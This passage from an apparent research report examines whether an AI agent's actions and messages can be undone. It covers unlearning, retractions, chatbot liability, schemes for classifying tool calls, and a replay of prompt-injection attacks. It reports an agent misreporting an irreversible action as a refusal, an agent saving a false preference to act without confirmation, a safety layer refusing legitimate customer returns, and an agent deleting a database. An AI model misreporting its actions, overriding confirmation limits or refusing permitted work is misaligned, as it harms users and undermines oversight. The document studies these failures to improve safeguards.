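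*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models can easily relearn information they were trained to forget. A model represents information internally as long lists of numbers, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Existing methods mostly change the directions with the most variation, and further training easily reverses those changes. Xiao and colleagues instead targeted directions with less variation and found that the model resisted relearning substantially better on three sets of test data. This is progress, though resistance to the attacks that researchers have tried is weaker evidence that the information is gone than retraining without the data.

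At present, unlearning therefore mostly makes a model less likely to reveal what it learned, rather than making it forget. That may be enough for a model that runs only on its provider's computers, since the provider can also filter the output and outsiders cannot alter the parameters. With an open-weight model, however, anyone can download the parameters and train them further. People who downloaded the old version can also keep using it after the provider publishes a corrected one.

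## Effects on other people's beliefs and plans

An agent can also give people false information. Suppose the office agent uses last year's price list and, at 10:00, emails a client an offer of 500 chairs at €40 each, when the correct price is €60. The office manager notices the mistake, and the company withdraws the offer at 11:00.

The company might hope to achieve three things by withdrawing it:

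- *Correcting a belief*: the client no longer thinks that the chairs cost €40.
- *Restoring a state of mind*: the client knows and suspects only what she did before the email arrived.
- *Undoing reliance*: the client gets back whatever she gave up because of the offer.

If the client reads the withdrawal immediately and believes it, her belief about the price is now correct. But she still knows about the first email, and she may suspect that the company could afford to sell for less than €60. Between the two emails, she also turned down a rival supplier's offer of the same chairs at €50. That offer expired at 10:30, and the withdrawal doesn't bring it back.

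### Why a retraction is not an inverse

Public announcement logic, which Jan Plaza introduced in 1989, gives an exact account of why the client cannot return to her earlier state of mind. It represents a person's knowledge as a set of *possible worlds*, the ways things might be as far as that person can tell. The person knows a statement if it is true in all of these worlds. When someone makes a truthful public announcement, the listeners rule out every world in which it is false.

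Let s be "the company emails a €40 offer at 10:00" and w be "the company is willing to sell at €40". The client's possible worlds change like this:

| Time | What the client learns | Worlds she cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00 | Nothing yet | s and w; s but not w; w but not s; neither |
| 10:00 | The company has sent the offer | s and w; s but not w |
| 11:00 | The company is not willing to sell at €40 | s but not w |

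To get back to the first row, the client would have to regain the worlds in which the company sent no offer, but announcements only ever remove worlds. For a plain fact such as s, the following always holds:

K s → [φ] K s

If the client knows about the offer, she will still know about it after any further truthful public announcement, including a retraction. Because the announcements are public, the company also knows that she knows, which may affect their next negotiation.

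This logic assumes that announcements are true, so it cannot describe a client who becomes certain of w and then stops believing it. Other versions rank the worlds by plausibility instead of removing them. Under one common rule, a listener who hears w moves every world in which w is true above all the others. Suppose one client expected a low price before the email and another expected a high one. After the offer, both find w more plausible than not, and after the retraction, both find it less plausible than not. The client who expected a high price is back where she started, but the other is not. As with the coin toss, we can't tell from the final state which starting state it came from, so no single message could restore both.

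Both versions also assume that everyone receives and remembers every announcement. If the client forwarded the offer to her director, the director may never see the withdrawal. If the client later forgets the whole exchange, she has more or less returned to her earlier state of mind, but if she remembers only the low price, she is still misinformed.

### How well corrections work

Psychologists have found that people can remember a correction and still reason from the claim it corrected. They call this the *continued influence effect*. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a series of 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. Two groups read in the fifth report that a closet had contained gas cylinders and cans of oil paint. One group read in the sixth report that the closet had been empty, and the other read this in the twelfth. A control group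 read from the start that the closet was empty.

The students then summarised the reports and answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Johnson and Seifert counted how often each student referred to the paint or gas as if it had been there:

| Group | Average references | Students who recalled the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | 3.5 | 90.9% |
| Later correction | 2.7 | 100% |
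| No mention of paint or gas | 1.0 | Not applicable |

The two corrected groups did not differ reliably from each other, so the first figure might still have influenced the client even if the company had corrected the price in its next message.

Johnson and Seifert published a larger set of these experiments in 1994. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated one of them with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave an average of 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on paint and gas, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read the false report. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment.

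Laurent and colleagues also discuss two experiments from 2019 in which the effect seemed to vanish. The control group in those experiments also read about paint and gas cylinders, but only in a statement that the closet had not contained them. Both groups then referred to the paint and gas equally often. Either the correction had worked completely, or mentioning the paint and gas, even to deny they were there, was enough to influence people.

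Estimates of how much influence remains after a correction vary widely. A 2012 review by Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues found that plain retractions typically only halve the number of references to a false claim. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is close to zero, so on average the corrections removed most of the misinformation's influence.

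Laboratory studies may overstate how well corrections work, however. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 tests of how far corrections reduce belief in false claims. The correlation was 0.48 for claims researchers had made up and only 0.14 for claims from the real world. A wrong price is probably more like the made-up claims, since the client had no earlier opinion to defend. If an agent repeated a popular health myth, the false belief would be harder to correct.

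A well-worded withdrawal also improves the company's chances. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when that source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction was delayed. (Johnson and Seifert found no benefit from correcting sooner, but their delay lasted only a few pages.) Laurent and colleagues suggest repeating the correction and replacing the false explanation with another one. "Our system used last year's price list, and the current price is €60" should work better than "please disregard our last email", because it explains where the €40 came from.

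### Explanations that outlive their evidence

People can hold on to conclusions they drew from a false message even after they reject the message. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, told students that they had done well or badly on an unfamiliar task, then explained that the results had been assigned at random. Both the students and observers who had watched the task and the explanation still judged the students' ability partly by the fake results. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*. When the researchers also described the perseverance process, the students' mistaken views of themselves generally disappeared.

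One likely cause is that people make up reasons for what they have heard. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave participants two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and asked some of them to explain the connection in writing. Participants tended to keep believing in the connection even after learning that the cases were fictitious. The client in the example may have told her director that the company must be clearing out old stock. She could then accept that €40 was a mistake and still believe that the chairs are about to be discontinued.

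The evidence is less clear when a false message concerns a person. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, some experiments found that a withdrawn accusation still affected people's impressions of the accused, and others did not. The accusation may continue to have an effect only if it fits with other things people have heard. If an agent wrongly reports that an employee missed a deadline, a retraction may work well for someone with a good record and badly for someone who is often late.

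### Asking people to disregard the truth

The client is right that the company once offered €40, so there is no false belief to correct. Jurors are in a similar position when a judge tells them to disregard a confession that the police obtained illegally. The confession may well be genuine, but they must decide as if they had never heard it. Studies of jurors are therefore better evidence about restoring a state of mind than studies of warehouse fires.

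*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out that appeals courts still treat such instructions as a sufficient safeguard.

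Sklansky argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that these instructions probably still work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than others. When an instruction is not enough, the judge can declare a mistrial, and a new jury hears the case without the excluded evidence. Replacing the jurors is the closest a court can get to restoring their earlier state of mind, but a company usually cannot ask its client to replace the people involved.

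### How long persuasion by AI lasts

Some beliefs changed by an AI system drift back without any correction. Researchers have tested for this by questioning people again some time after an AI system tried to persuade them. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the reduction had not shrunk after two months.

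Most later studies found that effects faded more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on people's political opinions remained a month after the conversation. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared conversations with an AI tutor and a textbook for correcting misconceptions. The tutor did better at first, but its advantage had shrunk after two months. Both groups still did better than people who had received neither. In a small experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was still detectable after two weeks.

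The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued for political positions in text conversations lasting about 14 minutes. Between five and ten months later, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated their opinions again. The figures show how far opinions had moved, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral:

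| Persuader | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (not distinguishable from zero) |

About 14% of the AI systems' effect remained. Nobody had retracted anything, so forgetting and later experience had removed the rest. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but an agent that talks to the same people every week could renew the effect before it fades. Fading would also be little help to the client with the chairs, who had to choose a supplier by 10:30.

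The effects of what people do while persuaded can outlast the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Around four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about donating, but the charity still had the money from the original donations.

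People in these conversations were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A company therefore cannot count on its clients to report its agent's false statements. Unless it checks the messages itself, it may take a very long time to notice a mistake.

### When people have already acted

Lawyers use the word *reliance* for what people do because they trust a statement or promise. Someone who receives an offer may book a venue, hire staff, sell old equipment or decline another offer. To prevent this kind of harm, the sender of a mistaken offer has to reach the recipient before she acts. In the example, the company had half an hour to do this but took an hour.

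In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a seller can usually withdraw an offer until the buyer accepts it. If the client had accepted at 10:45, the company might have had to sell at €40, unless she knew or should have known that the price was a mistake. She had turned down the rival but had not accepted the offer, so any claim would depend on her having relied on it.

Lon Fuller and William Perdue set out the standard analysis in "The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages" in 1936. They distinguished three interests that an award of money can protect. Suppose the client now has to buy the chairs from the company for €30,000:

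| Interest | Aim of the award | What the client would get |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The company returns whatever it received from her | Nothing, because she had paid nothing |
| Reliance | She is as well off as if the company had never made the offer | €5,000, because the rival would have charged €25,000 |
| Expectation | She is as well off as if the company had kept its promise | €10,000, because she would have paid €20,000 |

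The law comes closest to undoing the message when it protects the reliance interest. Fuller and Perdue included lost opportunities in this interest but recognised that they are hard to prove. The client can produce the rival's written offer, but someone who stopped looking for a better price has no such evidence. Fuller and Perdue gave this difficulty as one reason for courts to award the expectation measure instead.

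A person can sometimes recover money without a contract, under the doctrine of *promissory estoppel*. In the United States, a court may enforce a promise if the person who made it should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did rely on it, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy. English courts use the doctrine more narrowly, mainly as a defence, so the client generally could not sue on it alone.

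Two American cases show how compensation for relying on a promise can vary. In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), a builder won a school contract with a bid that relied on a subcontractor's paving price of $7,131.60. The next day, the subcontractor said the price was a mistake. The Supreme Court of California made it pay the extra $3,817 that the replacement firm charged, which gave the builder the benefit of the mistaken price. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a pharmacist accepted a job, resigned from his old one and turned down another offer, and then the new employer withdrew its offer. The Supreme Court of Minnesota did not give him back either job, and it based his damages on what he had lost by resigning and declining the other offer, not on the salary he had been promised.

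These awards are compensation in the same sense as a recovery program's refund, except that a court decides afterwards what is adequate. The company cannot know the cost when it sends the withdrawal, because it does not know what the client has done in the meantime. It can find out sooner by asking her. If she replies that she has just turned down a rival, the company might match the €50 price or persuade the rival to reopen its offer.

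### Moffatt v. Air Canada

According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Relying on this answer, Moffatt bought full-price return flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

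The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It also rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step, since earlier law had concentrated on automated tools that people had programmed in advance.

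The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages for the difference in fares, plus interest and tribunal fees. The tribunal said it aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the misleading advice. With correct advice, Moffatt might have applied before flying and paid the lower fare, and the award reproduces that outcome. But Moffatt might instead have stayed at home, since the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full price.

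An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023, nearly three months after Moffatt's flights, that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The correction was accurate and came from the airline itself, but it came too late to help Moffatt decide whether to travel. The payment, which arrived no earlier than 15 months after the trip, could not restore that choice.

In terms of the three senses, Moffatt's financial loss was reversible at a modest cost to the airline, though Moffatt had to pursue a legal claim to get the money. The decision to fly was not reversible even in principle. Tribunals and companies can calculate the difference between two fares much more easily than they can value a decision that somebody would have made differently.

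### Permanent changes that need no remedy

All useful communication changes what people believe, often permanently. If the office agent had sent the correct price, the client might have remembered it just as long, and nobody would have minded. As with the misspelled email, permanence alone does not make the wrong offer a problem.

This objection is correct, and it shows that restoring the client's earlier state of mind is the wrong goal. A better goal, as with the shared file, is the state that would exist without the agent's mistake. If the agent had sent the right price at 10:00, the client would have known that the chairs cost €60 and bought them from the rival for €50. After the withdrawal she knows the right price. She has also learned that the company's agent makes mistakes, which is true and useful to her, and the company has no good reason to want her to forget it. The company should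 put right any remaining influence of the false price on her judgement, and the €5,000 she lost by declining the rival's offer.

The harm from a lasting change of belief depends on what people believe and what they do about it. Even a true belief can be harmful, as when a client learns confidential prices. When the correction comes in time, a false belief can be harmless. For example, if the rival's offer had stayed open until noon, the wrong price would only have confused the client for an hour.

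A company can also discourage reliance in advance, for example by marking every price from its agent "subject to confirmation by our sales staff". A careful client would then keep other offers open while she waited for confirmation. But the rival's offer was about to expire, so the client might not have been able to wait. A court might then decide that she should not have relied on the agent's price, which would protect the company and leave her with the loss. The label would not replace a correction, since Walter and Murphy found that warning people beforehand reduced false beliefs less than rebutting the claim afterwards (a correlation of 0.16 against 0.38). It also slows down every correct offer, as delayed sending does.

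## Classifying actions before they are taken

A company that wants its agent to ask before doing anything irreversible needs to know in advance which actions are irreversible. A developer can label each tool beforehand, or a program can judge each call just before the agent makes it. Both are harder than they sound, because the same tool can often make both harmless and permanent changes.

### Five classes of tool call

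In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi published a labelling scheme called Reversibility Classes. Compared with the four classes of Zhai and colleagues, it adds one for actions that are hard but perhaps not impossible to undo:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal writes back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the principal |
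| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

If a call has several effects, the highest class applies. Any change to access rights, passwords or the availability of a service is at least R3, and a call that the program does not recognise is R4.

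The four mistakes in the office come out like this:

- The edit to the shared file is R1 if the drive keeps the old version and nobody outside the company has seen the new figures.
- The cancelled hotel booking is R2 if the manager can rebook at a known price, and R3 if the hotel has to agree to reinstate it.
- The deleted database is R3, because the IT administrator has to restore it. Without the backup it would be R4.
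- The emailed price list is R4.

R1 and R2 correspond roughly to "reversible at acceptable cost", and R3 includes many actions that are reversible only in principle. No class corresponds to "reversed before harm". A label can include an undo window, but not when a customer will need the data, because that changes from day to day. An edit to a hospital's medication records could therefore be labeled R1 even if a patient might get the wrong dose within the hour.

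*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes labelling an effect irreversible if the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state by itself. This label is easier to apply, but it puts a cancelled hotel booking in the same class as a leaked price list, since the software can't force the hotel to reinstate the room.

### Labels that depend on the details of a call

A tool that runs database commands can read one record or delete them all. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a tool by its most serious effect, then write rules that lower the class for particular harmless kinds of command. These rules have to be narrow because a command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may still call a function that changes something.

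Cursor, whose programming agent deleted PocketOS's database, describes the same difficulty with its own automatic reviewer. The command "python script.py" runs whatever is in the file, so nobody can judge it from the command alone. Cursor's reviewer is a small AI model that can open the file and look around the project before it decides. It can handle commands that no rule covers, but it can also misjudge them. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier uses no AI model to make this decision, so it gives the same answer to the same call every time, but its accuracy depends on the written rules.

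Waghmare and Sufi's program assigned the expected class in all 738 of their rule checks. They derived the expected classes from the program's own rules, so the result shows that the program follows its rules but not that the rules are right.

### Agreement about the labels

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They rated 333 tools R0. Of the other 203, which change or disclose something, they rated 115 (57%) R4. These are counts of available tools, and agents may use some far more often than others.

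Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving out two payment tools for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools (50.7%). Sufi gave a higher class to 67 and a lower class to six. The disagreement was mostly in the middle of the scale:

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
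| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The 50.7% agreement rate is low partly because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. If each class's agreement rate in the sample held across the whole registry, about 74% of all labels would match, but that figure is higher mainly because so many tools only read data. The boundary between R1 and R2 determines whether an agent may act without asking, and Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools across it.

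Neither figure measures how well two independent people would agree, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the tools, approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Some of the proposed ratings were wrong. For example, the system rated a tool for searching web pages as R0 even though the tool could also write its results to a file.

Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change, who could reverse it, and whether to allow for possible failures. Suppose moving a meeting in a calendar automatically emails everyone invited. A reviewer who follows the registry's convention would rate the change to the calendar and ignore the notification, so they could choose R1. A reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure would choose R4. Both may understand the classes well, but they need to know more about the company's calendar than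 they can learn from the tool's name.

### The hints that come with tools

Developers can use MCP's labels, known as hints, to show whether a tool is read-only, whether it is destructive, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to assign tools to their classes. They put read-only tools in R0 and other open-world tools in R4. Of the remaining tools, they put destructive ones in R3 and the rest in R1.

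The class derived from the hints differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared (24.5%). Most of the agreement was on read-only tools. Of the 80 tools that the registry put in R1, R2 or R3, the hints matched it for only ten. The hints could never give R2, because no combination of them means "someone can make up for this at a known cost".

If a company required approval for R2 and above, 61 tools would get different treatment under the two systems. Under the hints, 20 tools would run without the approval required under the registry, and 41 would need approval that they would not need under the registry. Ten tools rated irreversible in the registry were R0 based on their hints. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the registry, which is still a draft.

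A developer can also mislabel a tool deliberately. A malicious server could describe a deletion tool as read-only, so MCP's specification warns against trusting the hints unless they come from a trusted source.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their classes would have made an agent ask for approval at the right moments. They took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and marked each call where various rules would have paused the agent. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

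| When the agent has to ask | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| By class, counting web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| By class, counting web visits after reading data as possible leaks | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule paused 11 more attack actions than the rule about changing data, with only nine more requests. But without its treatment of web visits, the five classes did no better than asking before every change. The replay is good evidence for watching what an agent sends out after it has read something private, but it gives little reason to think that distinguishing R2 from R3 or R4 stops attacks.

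A request for approval also might not have prevented an attack. A busy person might have approved the action, and nobody reran the agents to see what they would do after a pause. Under the last rule, the agent would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per normal run, and only 119 of the 770 normal runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. People who get that many requests may stop reading them.

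### A score instead of a class

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each action a score from 0 to 1. Its handwritten rules for each tool fall into five tiers:

| Tier | What the tool does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Makes a change that another tool exactly undoes | w |
| T2 | Can undo its own change if a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
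| T3 | Makes a change that another action partly makes up for | w × (1 − L) |
| T4 | Uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | Affects the outside world, for example by sending an email | 0 |

Here w is the confidence of the person who wrote the rule, and L is the share of value lost in the repair, for example to a fee. A sequence's score is the lowest score of any step in it. POLAR refuses sequences that score below 0.80.

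Suppose an airline's agent wants to change a customer's baggage and flight. With invented weights, the scores are:

- baggage change (T2, w = 0.99, condition holds): 0.99
- flight change (T3, w = 0.95, L = 0.10): 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The lower of the two scores is 0.855, so the agent may go ahead. If it also plans to email the customer a travel certificate, that step is T5 and scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0 and POLAR blocks it.

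Taking the minimum stops a long list of harmless steps from hiding one irreversible step, which an average would allow. However, it ignores how small losses add up. Five flight changes at 0.855 score the same as one. If 0.855 were the chance of undoing each change, and the chances were independent, all five could be undone only about 46% of the time (0.855⁵). POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it to choose between recovery plans that have already passed.

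The score isn't really a probability, either, and it doesn't separate two cases that a manager would want to tell apart. A score of 0.80 might mean that the rule's author was certain the repair would lose a fifth of the value, or equally that the author expected the repair to lose nothing but had doubts.

### What POLAR's results measure

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They used six language models, most of them small, and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safety method. The reward for each run depended on whether the agent completed its task.

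POLAR raised the average reward in eight of the eighteen pairs of model and business. It helped four of the six models on the airline tasks, including Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.29 to 0.47. Five of the six did worse on the shop tasks, including gpt-oss-120B, which fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

The shop's results probably suffered because POLAR treated returns and exchanges as effects on the outside world and refused them. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to process a return. Customers contact a shop to return things, and a system should not refuse a return that the customer has clearly requested just because it is hard to reverse.

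Reward does not measure prevented harm, and the log can't be used to measure it either, because nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless. One of Kang and colleagues' comparisons also makes the airline results harder to interpret. They tested a version that accepted only T1 rules, and since no airline tool had a T1 rule, it blocked almost every change. It raised Qwen3 8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The difference is well within the noise, so refusing nearly every change may have worked about as well as looking for a way to undo it.

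### Recoverable actions that combine

Two actions that are each recoverable can be irreversible together. Suppose the company has one customer database and one backup. If the agent deletes only the backup, the administrator can copy the database again. If it deletes only the database, the administrator can restore it from the backup. If it deletes both, no copy is left. A list of labels written in advance would mark both deletions as recoverable, although each label is correct only while the other copy exists.

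This cannot happen if each label describes the action in the state in which the agent actually takes it. Suppose two actions take the world from state s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂. If there is a way back from s₂ to s₁ and another from s₁ to s₀, taking both in turn restores s₀. In the example, the backup no longer exists when the agent deletes the database, so there is no way back from s₂ to s₁, and the deletion should have been labeled R4.

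The description of the state also has to include whatever a later repair will need. Suppose the shared drive keeps 30 earlier versions of each file, and the agent saves a file 31 times. After each save, a colleague could restore the previous version, but the 31st save removes the original from the history. If the description covered only the file's contents, all 31 saves would be classified as restorable.

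The argument about s₀, s₁ and s₂ works only for reversibility in principle. Ten repairs that each take the administrator an hour may take ten hours in total. Each repair might be cheap and quick enough on its own, but all ten could cost too much or finish after the harm has begun.

POLAR could catch the deletion of the last copy in some cases. It updates its record of the current state at every turn, so a rule with the condition "a backup exists" would fail once the backup was gone. But if the agent proposed both deletions at once, the version that Kang and colleagues tested would check them against the state before either deletion. Both deletions, and the sequence as a whole, could then score well unless POLAR's separate check for conflicting changes caught the problem.

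Two agents can cause the same loss even if each one checks first. One agent sees that the database exists and deletes the backup to save space. At the same moment, the other sees that the backup exists and deletes the database, which it takes for an old copy. Database designers call this *write skew* and prevent it by making the check and the change a single step that nothing else can interrupt. A storage provider could do the same and refuse any request to delete the last remaining copy, which would protect the data without anyone having to predict the sequence of deletions.

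### How common irreversible actions are

In February 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in its sample. Claude assigned the labels. Privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. Some of the calls may have been simulations or security tests with no real-world effects.

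Claude also judged each call separately, so two deletions like those in the database example could both have counted as reversible. The figure also depends on what "irreversible" means, and the main text leaves its definitions to an appendix. Its example of an irreversible action, an email to a customer, would be R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, but readers can't tell from the headline figure alone whether a cancelled booking counts. The figure also doesn't mean that agents could undo the other 99.2% of calls, since many only read something and leave nothing to undo.

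Even a rate of 0.8% is high for an agent that makes many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in 100 calls would be:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

So 55% of such runs would include an irreversible action. With 500 calls, the figure would be 98%.

Real calls are not independent. An agent that answers customers may send emails all day, while one that tidies up code sends none. Suppose all the irreversible calls came from a tenth of the runs, with 100 calls in each run. Those runs would average eight irreversible calls each, and nearly all would contain at least one, but at most 10% of all runs would contain any. The 55% therefore illustrates how quickly a small rate adds up, and the true share of runs with an irreversible call could be much lower. A company would find its own agent's rate far more useful than the average.

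Other measurements suggest that agents are getting more tools that change things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools were for medium-stakes work. Stein's category includes both editing a file and sending an email, so the rise doesn't show how many of the actions were irreversible.

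The UK AI Security Institute counted 46 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Many handled cryptocurrency transactions, which the institute calls "potentially irreversible". The count covers servers that developers had published, and some may have had few users. But the growth suggests that a rate of irreversible actions measured in early 2026 could already be too low.

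### Whether agents recognise an irreversible step

If nobody has labelled an action, the agent may have to judge how reversible it is. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this with pictures of simulated robots, some of them in situations from which they could not recover. Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, could hardly identify these situations when asked. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the pictures did much better, so the representation contained the relevant information. But detectors trained on one kind of task did not work well on others, because different tasks fail in different ways.

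A different problem for office agents is that they may know an action is irreversible and still apply it to the wrong thing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to do tasks such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and gave them a tool that did so irreversibly. In some runs, two reservations matched the name, so the right response was to find out which one the user meant.

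When only one reservation matched, 36 older agents acted in 80% of runs on average. When two matched and the search listed both, they acted in 20%. When the search listed only one but gave the total as two, they acted in 54%. Most of the agents could report that total correctly when asked, so they acted despite having the information.

Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted in either of the runs with two visible matches. But when the search returned only one of the two reservations and gave no sign of the other, they cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's tools show the same thing in two situations, it will act equally often in both until it asks the user. More caution about irreversible actions would therefore reduce cancellations just as much when only one reservation exists, so the remedy is a better search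 tool.

Adding a restore tool made the action reversible. When 13 of the older agents were told about the tool, those that had held back acted more often. That would be reasonable if they also told the user about the other reservation, so that the user could object in time. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search gave a total of two, 11 mentioned the other reservation in at most half of those runs. Labelling an action "reversible" can therefore make a mistake more likely without making anyone notice it sooner, and the restore tool doesn't help Sophia Silva if she only discovers the mistake at the airport.

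An agent's account of what it did may not help the user notice an irreversible action. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found cases in which an agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Someone who checked only the final message would wrongly record a success. *Always-On Agents* proposes a test that scores what an agent has changed and how well it can recover, rather than only the quality of its answers.

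Agents can also learn to ignore the distinction. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file added that morning and tells it not to ask for confirmation. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action "even for irreversible actions", which the user never said. The next request is to remove a repeatedly failing step that reapplies access rules to stored data. Without the note, the agent asked first and did nothing unsafe in ten runs. A company that relies on its agent to stop at irreversible actions should check the agent's saved notes on when to stop.

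### The wording of rules for AI systems

Developers' policies and laws also refer to reversibility, but they apply it to different things. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system.

A bank employee can easily reverse a system's recommendation to refuse a loan by approving the loan, but an agent's output may be an email that has already arrived. Article 14 sets no limit on the cost of a reversal and no deadline for it. Under that wording, an official who overturned a decision weeks after it had caused somebody to lose their home would still have reversed the output. A stop button prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones.

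Anthropic's constitution applies the word "irreversible" to harm, whereas the company's measurement of tool calls applied it to actions. A reversible action can cause irreversible harm. For example, a hospital can restore its medication records but not undo a wrong dose. Harm can also be reversible when the action is not, as when Air Canada could repay Moffatt's extra fare but not undo the flight.

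Harm is closer to what people care about, but it would be much harder for a program to label in advance because it depends on who is affected and what they do next. Under its constitution, Claude should take special care just before a potentially destructive action, when pausing for human approval is most likely to be worth the delay. This advice is useful even when it is unclear how to classify the action.

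## Which sense of reversibility the low-stakes argument needs

Christiano published a mathematical version of the low-stakes argument in 2021, so it is possible to work out which of the three senses of "reversible" the argument needs.

### The premises and the limit on total loss

Suppose that an AI system makes T decisions, one after another. The argument has four premises:

1. No single decision can change expected utility by more than ρ (the Greek letter rho). Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.
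2. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k. The retraining latency, k, is therefore the number of decisions that the system makes before a mistake changes its behaviour.
3. The objective, which is the score that training pushes the system to raise, judges each decision correctly.
4. Online training, which continues while people are using the system, works well enough.

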